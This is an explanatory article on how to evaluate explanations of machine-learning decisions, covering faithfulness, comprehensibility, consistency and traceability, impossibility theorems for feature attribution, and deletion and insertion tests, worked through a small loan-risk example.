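# Evaluating Explanations of AI Model Decisions: Accuracy, Comprehensibility, Consistency and Traceability

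## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and the four questions asked of it

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray, into an output, such as a risk score or a diagnosis, using a calculation that its developers fitted to past examples. Often nobody can say in plain words why an input led to an output. The calculation may be too complicated for a person to follow, or it may be simple enough but kept secret by the company that owns it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls both kinds of model black boxes. Research on how to supply the missing reasons is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) or interpretable machine learning.

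In this field, an explanation is information meant to show why a model produced a particular output for a given input. Because it is a claim about the model, it can be correct even when the model's decision is wrong. For example, if a bank's program refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, "the program refused because of your debts" can still be a correct explanation.

People want explanations for different purposes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss three that matter to the person on the receiving end: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a different one next time. Developers have a purpose of their own, which is to find out what is wrong with the model. An explanation can serve one of these and fail another, so it helps to split "is this a good explanation?" into narrower questions:

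- Does the explanation reflect what the model did to reach its output? (accuracy)
- Can the people who receive it understand it and use it? (comprehensibility)
- Do similar cases, decided by the same model, get similar explanations? (consistency)
- Does it lead back to the inputs or training examples behind the decision, so that someone can find a fault and correct it? (traceability)

These four questions are a convenient way to divide the subject and do not come from any official standard. Published lists of criteria divide it differently, and *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) found many criteria that went by several names.

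### Forms of explanation

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a risk score of 1.0 and the lender refuses the loan. A *feature attribution* assigns each feature of the application a number for how much it contributed to that score, say 0.55 for debt and 0.45 for missed payments. When the input is an image, the numbers usually appear as a heat map over the pixels.

A *rationale* names part of the input as the reason, such as "debt", without giving numbers. The term is most common in work on text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the snippets of a document that support an output, such as the sentence that marks a film review as negative. Highlighting single words can fail to show the reason, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a fact-checking case that depends on matching "Los Angeles County" with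 "the most populous county in the USA". Highlighting only "California" and "USA" tells a reader little about that match.

A *counterfactual* describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1000 less debt. Anyone who can query the model can look for such a change without seeing inside it, and the applicant gets something to act on. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that identifying it requires information about their circumstances that the model lacks.

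An explanation can also consist of *similar past cases*, such as "of the ten earlier applicants whose figures were closest to yours, eight defaulted". Nearest-neighbour models decide by looking up the closest cases in their training data, so those cases are the actual grounds of the decision. For any other model, they are an illustration chosen after the decision was made.

A *stand-in model* (also called a surrogate, proxy or mimic) is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) describe the usual procedure as teacher and student, in which developers train a small model to reproduce the complicated model's outputs. A stand-in can imitate the whole model or only its behaviour around one decision. The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* gives an example of the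 second kind, a small decision tree that explains one cancer-risk prediction.

Last, a language model can *write the explanation itself*, for example "I recommended refusal because the applicant's debts are high." Sun distinguishes systems that answer first and then explain, systems that explain first and derive the answer from the explanation, and systems that generate both together. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, belongs to the second group. This text can influence the answer, but Sun warns that it may still only justify an answer that other factors had already determined.

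### Models that people can read, and explanations made afterwards

Most of these forms are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them for a model that already exists. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly. Rudin's example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. On that data, they did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions.

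Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models, partly because a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A stand-in that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which one.

That argument is sound, but it does not show that a readable model exists for every task. Rudin's claim that simple models lose little predictive accuracy (how often a model's outputs are right) is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and that readable models can take a lot of computation and expert time to build. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that "inherently interpretable" is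 a claim that somebody has to verify. Researchers once regarded attention weights, the internal numbers by which a network mixes information from different words, as inherently interpretable, until later experiments cast doubt on this view.

### Accuracy

The accuracy of an explanation is how far it reflects what the model did to reach its output. In the literature it is usually called faithfulness or fidelity, and sometimes correctness or soundness. It differs from predictive accuracy, because an explanation can be accurate or inaccurate no matter how often the model's predictions are right.

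An explanation can match a model's outputs without accurately describing how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in this data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race beyond those correlations, in which case the two models would agree on most people for different reasons.

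An explanation can look right without being accurate. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a human expert would expect, whether or not the model worked that way, and Jacovi and Goldberg spend much of their paper arguing that it should not be confused with accuracy. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model. On their view, neither readers' approval nor their success at a task can establish that an explanation is accurate. Readers who knew enough about how the model worked to judge this would not need the explanation.

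What one can do is interfere with the input and watch the output. Tests of this kind are called perturbation tests, and DeYoung and colleagues give two basic ones for a rationale. Write f(x) for the model's confidence in its answer on input x, and r for the part of x that the rationale names:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Both are drops in confidence. A good rationale has a large comprehensiveness score, because the answer suffers when it is gone, and a sufficiency score near zero, because the answer survives on the rationale alone. (The second name misleads: a high "sufficiency" score means that the rationale was *not* sufficient.)

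An example small enough to check by hand shows how the two can diverge. A lender's model uses two scores for each applicant, d for debt and m for missed payments. The risk is the larger score, max(d, m), and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is 0.8 or above. Removing a score means setting it to the reference value, 0. Applicant 1 has a debt score of 1.0 and a missed-payments score of 0.9. Applicant 2 has a debt score of 0.9 and a missed-payments score of 1.0. Both have a risk of 1.0, so the lender refuses both.

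Take the possible rationales for applicant 1:

| Rationale | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Missed payments | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Both | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 |

"Debt" has a perfect sufficiency score because the risk is still 1.0 when only the debt score is kept. But removing debt lowers the risk only to 0.9, and the lender still refuses, because there is a second sufficient reason. Someone who ran only the sufficiency test would therefore call the explanation accurate, while someone who only tested removing debt would conclude that the explanation had found almost nothing.

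The results also depend on how inputs are removed. With a reference value of 0.5 instead of 0, the rationale "both" would score 0.5 on comprehensiveness instead of 1.0, even though the model is the same. A loan applicant can really have zero debt, but a sentence with half its words cut out is not a realistic input. Sun notes that such interventions can shift the input away from anything the model normally handles, remove useful context along with the highlighted words, or check only one kind of dependence.

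Even so, the tests measure something that human approval does not. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights on film reviews with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs around one input. The attention weights agreed better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 would be perfect). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129, so LIME's explanations were more accurate by this test despite being less plausible.

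Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would ask how accurate a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of judging it either faithful or unfaithful. In the lender example, "debt" is a partly accurate explanation because it accounts for half of applicant 1's refusal.

### Comprehensibility

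Comprehensibility is how well the intended audience understands an explanation and can use it. Yang and colleagues include it in what they call persuasibility, and Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat the part that a computer can calculate as compactness or complexity. Comprehensibility depends heavily on the audience. In Yang and colleagues' example, the engineers of a self-driving car may want a sophisticated account of its behaviour, while the driver needs one short enough to understand while driving.

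The easy way to measure comprehensibility is to count the features with a non-zero weight, or the rules. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, as a reason to prefer sparse models. By this measure, "debt" is a more comprehensible explanation for applicant 1 than "debt and missed payments", but it is also more likely to mislead him because it leaves out the second reason.

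Besides size, the textbook chapter offers another measure, which is how well people can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation. Researchers call this forward simulation. A reader given the explanation "debt" would probably predict that the lender would approve applicant 1 if he paid off everything he owed, but the lender would still refuse him. A reader given "we take the worse of your two scores and refuse at 0.8" would predict the refusal correctly. This explanation does worse on the counts because it is longer, and the counts measure only brevity, not understanding.

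An explanation can also be easy to understand but contain too little information to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. Each shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them, and a person who saw only the husky map would feel that they had understood the decision.

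### Consistency

Consistency is the degree to which similar cases decided by the same model get similar explanations. It is also called stability or robustness, and its absence is called sensitivity. The field's terminology is most confusing here. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* uses "stability" for this property and "consistency" for agreement between the explanations of different models trained for the same task. One of the surveys that Löfström and colleagues reviewed uses "consistency" for the requirement that non-identical cases have different explanations.

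The two applicants have similar data and the same outcome. But if the lender's notice gives only the top reason, applicant 1 sees "debt" and applicant 2 sees "missed payments".

Attributions need not flip in this way. One standard attribution is the Shapley value, a feature's contribution averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Applicant 1 has two features, so there are two orders. If debt is added first, it raises the risk from 0 to 1.0, and missed payments then add nothing. If missed payments are added first, they raise the risk to 0.9, and debt adds the last 0.1. The Shapley value is therefore (1.0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for debt and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 for missed payments. These sum to the risk of 1.0. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out the general rule that Shapley values and the model's output on an empty input always add up to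 the output being explained. Researchers call this property "local accuracy", but it is much weaker than accuracy in the sense above.

Another common attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. A slight rise in applicant 1's debt score raises the risk by the same amount, and a slight rise in his missed-payments score doesn't change it, so his gradient is (1, 0).

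| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (d, m) | (1.0, 0.9) | (0.9, 1.0) |
| Top reason | debt | missed payments |
| Shapley values | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

We can measure the difference by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. The straight-line distance between the applicants is about 0.14. The Shapley values also change by about 0.14, a ratio of 1, while the gradients change by about 1.41, a ratio of 10. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They call the largest such ratio within a small distance of a case a local Lipschitz estimate, after the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast a function can change.

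They add that no single value of the estimate is ideal, and that it serves to compare methods. Subhash and colleagues point out that methods which report on different scales will get different ratios for that reason alone. In the lender's case both pairs of numbers add up to 1, so the comparison is fair. The estimate also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Within a distance of 0.05 of applicant 1, the gradient never changes, and the estimate is a perfect 0. At a distance of 0.1, the neighbourhood crosses the line where missed payments overtake debt, and the estimate jumps to about 20.

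The flip in the gradients is accurate, because one score sets the risk for the first applicant and the other score sets it for the second. Many researchers have reasoned as if such a flip were a fault in the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to an assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so two different explanations cannot both be true. The assumption fails here because the lender makes the same decision on both applicants for different reasons.

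Rudin's readable rule list behaves the same way. It predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with two prior offences because of his age and sex. A year later, if his record is unchanged, it predicts an arrest because of his age and prior offences. Both explanations are accurate, since the rules are the model.

Consistency can therefore conflict with accuracy, and a high consistency score means little alone, because a notice that gave every applicant the same reason would be perfectly consistent. Subhash and colleagues observe that a strict cap on the change ratio makes explanations insensitive even to the small changes that alter the model's prediction. They would maximize robustness while requiring a set level of accuracy, which seems the right priority. In the lender's case, a notice that gives both reasons is accurate and consistent.

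### Traceability

Traceability is how well an explanation lets a person trace a decision back to the input features or training examples behind it, so that they can find and correct a fault. The property has no settled name. Writers tend to speak of debugging or troubleshooting, and to treat it as a use of explanations rather than a property of them.

Applicant 1 is given "debt" as the reason for his refusal, so he clears his debts. His debt score falls to 0, but his risk only falls to 0.9, and the lender refuses him again. Suppose a clerk had copied the missed payments from another customer's file by mistake. A developer who looked into the first refusal and read "debt" would check the debt records, find them in order and close the case. The developer could have found the error from the Shapley values, which attribute 0.45 of the risk to missed payments, but not from the gradient, which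 is zero for that score. A full counterfactual would also have helped, because it would have shown that both scores must fall below 0.8.

Rudin notes that typing errors seem to be frequent in the data behind COMPAS scores. If each of the more than 130 factors had a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, over half of the questionnaires would contain at least one mistake.

Other faults lie in the training data, and checking one applicant's file will not reveal them. Rudin recounts that Zech and colleagues noticed their network for reading X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which appeared on the images and described the type of machine. This is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. A heat map over the X-ray can point a developer to the word. To find out which training images led the network to use it, the developer needs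 training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples caused a given output.

The best explanation for tracing a fault may differ from the best one for showing the general pattern. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider an image classifier that responds to the object and, for some inputs, to background noise. A developer who wants to trace an output exactly back to the input needs to see the noise, even if it makes the explanations erratic. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon being predicted is better off seeing only the stable features.

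## Mathematical proofs about accuracy and consistency

The lender's case shows that accuracy and consistency can conflict, but one invented model cannot show how general the conflict is. Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can establish that no explanation method, including methods that don't exist yet, has a certain combination of properties. But a proof applies only where its assumptions about the models and methods hold, and it does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

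### Completeness and linearity

Many attribution methods compare the input with a baseline. This can be a single reference input, such as an applicant with no debt or an all-black image, or a whole collection of inputs, such as the training data. A method is *complete* if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline:

sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

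For Shapley values, this is the "local accuracy" described earlier.

A method is *linear* if it handles separate parts of a model separately. Suppose a model adds a function of debt to a function of income. A linear method gives debt the same attribution it would get if the debt function were the whole model.

SHAP, a widely used family of methods for calculating Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and adds up the effect of each feature along the way. Methods with both properties can still give different attributions. Applicant 1's debt score is the larger one all along that line, so Integrated Gradients attributes 1.0 to debt and 0 to missed payments. The Shapley values were 0.55 for debt and 0.45 for missed payments, which also add up to 1.0.

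### What an attribution reveals about changing the input

People often use attributions to answer what-if questions, such as whether an applicant's risk score would fall if he used less of his credit limit, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any complete and linear method, we can't safely infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature raises the output, or from a zero that the feature makes no difference.

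The reason is visible in a model with a single feature, u, the share of his credit limit that an applicant uses. He uses half of it, so u = 0.5, and the baseline is u = 0. Here are four models that all give him a risk of 0.5:

| Risk as a function of u | Risk at u = 0 | Attribution to u | If he uses slightly less credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.5 | risk falls |
| 3u up to u = 0.25, then 1 − u | 0 | 0.5 | risk rises |
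| 2u up to u = 0.25, then 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no change |
| 0.5 − u up to u = 0.25, then u | 0.5 | 0 | risk falls |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the risk at 0.5 minus the risk at 0. The first three models therefore have the same attribution, although they imply different advice for the applicant. In the last model, u has an attribution of zero even though any small change in u changes the risk by the same amount. Linearity extends this to larger models, because adding features that don't interact with u doesn't change u's attribution.

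The theorem states this as a limit on any rule that uses an attribution to answer whether the risk would rise or fall. Each rule has a worst success rate over all models where the risk falls, and another over all models where it rises. For a complete and linear method, these two rates add up to at most 1, which is also the total for someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin (0.5 + 0.5).

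The proof follows directly from the table. The first two models have the same attribution, so the rule must output "falls" with the same probability p for both. It is therefore right with probability p on the first model and 1 − p on the second.

This is a worst-case result. The attribution alone doesn't guarantee that people who rely on SHAP will be right more than half the time, though they may be. Nor does the result make the attributions false. In the first three models, 0.5 correctly measures how much higher the risk is than it would be at zero, but the applicant was asking about a small change from where he is now. That difference is also why the Shapley values could expose the clerk's mistake in the two-score lender and the gradient could not. Finding the mistake meant asking what would happen if the whole score were wrong.

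Such mistakes also have consequences outside lending. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. The theorem covers features that can take many values, while a criterion is either kept or dropped, but the inference can fail for yes-or-no features too. If a criterion improves the result by some amount on its own and worsens it by the same amount when another criterion is already in place, the two effects cancel and its Shapley value is zero.

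#### Do the assumptions hold?

One of the theorem's two main assumptions is that the feature can vary around its current value and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. This nearly always holds, because a baseline of zeros or training examples will include values far from the case in question.

The other assumption is that the type of model is flexible enough to take the shapes in the table, with any behaviour near the input and a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but purely linear models can't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. Models built from decision trees have steps instead of slopes, so they don't strictly meet the assumption, but one could build similar counterexamples from steps.

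The theorem is most open to doubt in its second assumption, which covers every function that a network could represent. Training on real data might produce only well-behaved ones. Outside knowledge can also help. For example, if a lender builds its model so that risk never falls as debt rises, people can tell which direction is better without an attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues tried to address this doubt in two ways. They first looked at simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong direction for the curve at least a quarter of the time. This bound requires the baseline to average zero, a condition missing from their statement of the result. With n = 2 and a single baseline input of 0.8, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. The error rate can therefore depend heavily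 on the baseline.

For their second check, they trained ten networks on each of five tables of data, including one of credit applications, and three sets of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared what the network did with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over nearby points. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

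So the problem affects ordinary trained networks, at least for this kind of question. The image results are harder to apply because the experiment treated each pixel as a feature. A developer worried about a watermark needs a different test, one that shows the effect of changing hundreds of pixels together.

#### Asking the model directly

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model until the answer is clear. They work this out for shortcuts. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the question is whether it moves by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. For one feature, n random queries detect such a change with probability

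1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report one that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The cost rises exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, they put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%, and at the same rate twenty features would take around 200 million.

These query counts are for the worst possible model, and a real one may need far fewer. The harder problem is that developers can use this approach only to test something they already suspect, such as the watermark. It doesn't help someone who doesn't know which of several thousand pixels to worry about and hoped the attribution would show them.

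### Rankings that survive retraining

Everything above concerns a single fixed model. If a lender retrains its model with a different random seed, the predictions may hardly change but the explanations may. In a May 2026 preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that this is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated.

They study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP values across many cases. They want such a ranking to be:

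- faithful: it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attributions do
- stable: it is the same for every retrained model
- complete: it puts every pair of features in order

"Complete" here does not refer to the sum of the attributions. "Stable" means agreement across retrained models, whereas consistency, as defined earlier, concerns how a single model decides similar cases.

The proof depends on a condition called the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The name comes from the Rashomon effect, the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

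Suppose a lender scores each applicant's debt, d, and monthly repayments, r, and the two scores are practically equal for everyone in the training data. One training run produces the model 0.7d + 0.3r and the next produces 0.3d + 0.7r. Because d and r barely differ, the two models give each of these applicants almost the same risk. But for an applicant who scores 0.8 on both, with a baseline of zero, the attributions are 0.56 for debt and 0.24 for repayments under the first model, and the reverse under the second.

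A complete and stable ranking cannot match both models. If it is complete, it has to put one feature first, say debt. If it is also stable, debt comes first for the second model too, which is wrong because that model relies more on repayments. Putting repayments first would be wrong for the first model.

Caraker and colleagues' setup has a flaw. Under their definition of "faithful", a ranking must put debt first to match the first model and repayments first to match the second. No single ranking can do both, whether or not it is complete, so the theorem describes a conflict between two requirements, not three. The third, completeness, matters only if "faithful" has the weaker meaning that a ranking must never *reverse* a model's order. A tie is then acceptable, and their proposed solution relies on this weaker meaning.

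The difference matters to anyone refused a loan, because the lender used one model, and a ranking can describe that model with perfect accuracy. The conflict arises only when the same ranking must also describe models the lender didn't use. If the first model made the decision, "debt counted for more than repayments" is an accurate explanation, even though the explanation would be different for a retrained model.

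#### How often rankings flip

For correlation to make the rankings of two features flip, the features must also be about equally important. In a standard breast-cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across 50 retrained models, close to the maximum of 50%. Two others with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance had a flip rate of 2%. In loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none was unstable.

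Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. This shows that the problem is common, though a dataset with dozens of features can easily have one unstable pair. In the breast-cancer test, part of the apparent instability came from using different training and test cases for each model. Keeping these the same across models reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

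The paper's figures for lending vary so much that they are hard to use. According to the introduction, income and debt-to-income ratio can swap places in roughly half of retrained models, but the rate was 8% in the paper's own synthetic credit data, where these two features had a correlation of 0.99. In a simulation with five income features correlated at 0.7, 43% of refused applicants would get a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. In another simulation, with two features at the same correlation, there were no changes. The risk to applicants is plausible, but a lender would have to measure it on its own model.

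#### Averages and ties

Caraker and colleagues favour training many models, averaging their attributions, and reporting a tie when the remaining difference is too small to trust. In the example, debt and repayments both average 0.40, so the lender would list them as joint reasons in its notice.

On synthetic data with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging worked less well for the worst breast-cancer pair, which still had a flip rate of 30% with 25 models. The rate reached zero with 50 models, but that may mean little because the test had only 50 models to draw from. By the paper's formula, getting this pair below 5% takes about 120 models.

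A developer can also keep a single model and not rank features whose confidence intervals overlap. In the same synthetic data, this left nearly half of the correlated pairs unranked. Removing one of two redundant features avoids the problem, but this may lose useful information.

Averaging doesn't change the lender's predictions, but the explanation then describes the general tendency of models trained on this data rather than the model that refused the applicant. That model gave debt more than twice the weight of repayments, while the averages are 0.40 for each. Caraker and colleagues accept this and recommend single-model attributions, with a warning about instability, for debugging a deployed model. For a notice to an applicant, "debt and repayments together" may be the better reason, since it is true of both models.

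#### What the machine checked

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. They report 305 theorems and lemmas with no gaps. The check exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions.

For the central theorem, however, Lean confirms only that *if* retrained models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking meets all three demands. This is the four-line argument above, which was already in little doubt. Experiments are needed to show whether real models rank features in opposite orders. The more detailed results rest on up to 16 further assumptions, one of which is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model's decision trees use it. On the breast-cancer data, the ratio between the two varied by about 35% for the simplest trees and 66% for deeper ones, and the preprint presents the resulting formulas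 as order-of-magnitude predictions.

Lean also can't check the experiments or the prose around the proofs, and both contain errors. Two tables that appear to describe the same setting, with a correlation of 0.9 and a small difference between the features' true effects, give flip rates of 48% and 0%. The preprint also wrongly states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both properties. The core theorem can still be trusted because it is simple enough to check by hand, but the experimental results need replication.

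### Trading accuracy against consistency and simplicity

Another proof concerns consistency in the original sense, where one model decides similar cases. As Bilodeau and colleagues recount, Fokkema and colleagues showed that attributions which change only gradually with the input can fail to give correct advice near a model's decision boundary. The two-score lender example shows why one might expect this. Correct advice about which score to cut has to switch at the line where missed payments overtake debt, so an explanation that can only change gradually will be wrong somewhere near that line.

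Subhash and colleagues note that an explanation's sensitivity depends partly on how sharply the model curves, but that some methods produce explanations that change faster than the model does. Removing this extra variation does not make the explanations less accurate, but making them any more consistent requires someone to choose how much accuracy to give up.

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, make this choice explicit. They give each property a loss, a number that is zero when the property is perfect and grows as it gets worse. For a set of inputs x₁, x₂, … with gradients g₁, g₂, … and explanations w₁, w₂, …, three of the losses are:

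- faithfulness: the sum of ‖wₙ − gₙ‖², the squared distance between each explanation and the model's gradient
- robustness: the sum of ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² over pairs of inputs, with more weight on pairs that are similar
- complexity: the sum of the absolute sizes of all the attributions

A fourth property, smoothness, means that similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar attributions. The user sets a weight for each loss, and the program finds the explanations with the smallest weighted total. The properties conflict, and Tadesse and colleagues observe that no explanation can be best on all four unless the model is linear.

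The two applicants make an easy test case. Their gradients were (1, 0) and (0, 1), for debt and missed payments. Using only faithfulness and robustness, and counting the pair of applicants once, the best explanations are:

| Weights (faithfulness, robustness) | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.44 | 0.22 |
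| 0.2, 0.8 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.79 | 0.02 |

As the weight on robustness grows, both explanations move towards (0.5, 0.5). The last row is almost the same as the applicants' Shapley values, 0.55 and 0.45. So by these measures, Shapley values gain robustness at a large loss of faithfulness.

The first row is the most accurate only if accuracy means matching the gradient. The gradient for applicant 1 leaves out his second sufficient reason for refusal, which the last row includes. Tadesse and colleagues offer a second faithfulness loss, which measures how well the attributions multiplied by the feature values reproduce the model's output. The weights let a user balance two formulas, but those formulas may not capture what the user cares about.

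Accuracy and simplicity can conflict even when the model is linear. The model 0.7d + 0.3r, for example, has the gradient (0.7, 0.3) for everyone. With equal weights on faithfulness and complexity, the best explanation is (0.2, 0), which names only one feature, as a short notice might, but understates the effect of debt by more than two-thirds.

Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with four others, mostly on simple mathematical functions of three variables. Their results show that the usual way of making explanations steadier, averaging, can fail. Users of SmoothGrad expect a wider average to make explanations more robust but less faithful. For the function x³, the gradient is 3x², and averaging it over random noise of size s adds 3s² to every explanation. This makes the explanations less faithful but leaves the differences between them unchanged, so they are no more robust. For eˣ,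 averaging multiplies every gradient by the same number above 1, which makes the explanations both less faithful and less robust.

Two newer methods did better but still had limits. One combines existing explanations, so the quality of its results is limited by those explanations. The other searches at random for good compromises and sometimes missed whole regions of them. The optimised explanations covered the full range of compromises on most functions.

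That success partly follows from how the methods were scored, since this method minimises the same losses that the comparison used. The evidence on realistic models is also limited. For ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, Tadesse and colleagues showed that explanations calculated from up to 1,000 sample images had a total loss close to the lowest possible with advance knowledge of the images to be explained. They then compared the heat maps with SmoothGrad's on individual photographs. The experiments involved no users, so they do not show which weights would help a person with a given task. The method also becomes slow for some combinations of properties.

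## Automated tests on trained models

Proofs set limits for whole classes of explanation methods, but a developer also needs to know how a particular method performs on a particular trained model. The easiest way to find out is an automated test, which needs no human judge. Simple examples are the tests for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which delete part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. Most automated tests of accuracy extend this idea and share its main weakness, which is that an input with parts missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may then mean little.

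### Deletion and insertion curves

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a rationale, so somebody first has to decide how many features it includes. A deletion curve avoids that decision by testing an attribution's whole ranking of the features:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, then the top two, and so on until none are left, and record the model's output each time.
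3. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the top-ranked features matter, the output falls early on the deletion curve and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts with every feature at its neutral value and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a large area is good. The experiments in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combine the two measures by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

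Applicant 1 has a debt score of 1.0 and a missed-payments score of 0.9, and his risk is the larger of the two. There are only two ways to rank his features:

| Ranked first | Risk as scores are removed | Risk as scores are restored | Insertion area − deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1.0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05 |
| Missed payments | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05 |

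The test correctly favours putting debt first, but the curves depend only on the order of the features, not on the size of their attributions. The Shapley values (0.55 and 0.45) and the gradient (1 and 0) both put debt first, so they get the same test result, even though the gradient omits the second reason for refusing the applicant. An alternative called the Minimal Deletion Set involves searching for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. For applicant 1, that means removing both scores.

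The results also depend on the neutral value. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes an early deletion test that filled 9-by-9-pixel squares with random values, and an insertion test that restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that such choices strongly affect how attribution methods rank on these tests.

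The choice of neutral value can reverse a ranking. Suppose another lender calculates risk as 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × missed payments, and an applicant scores 0.8 on both. If the neutral value is zero, removing debt lowers the risk by 0.48 and removing missed payments lowers it by 0.32. If the neutral value is the average applicant's score, say 0.7 for debt and 0.1 for missed payments, the falls are 0.06 and 0.28. An explanation that ranks debt first therefore scores better than one that ranks missed payments first when the deletion test uses zero, but worse when it uses the average.

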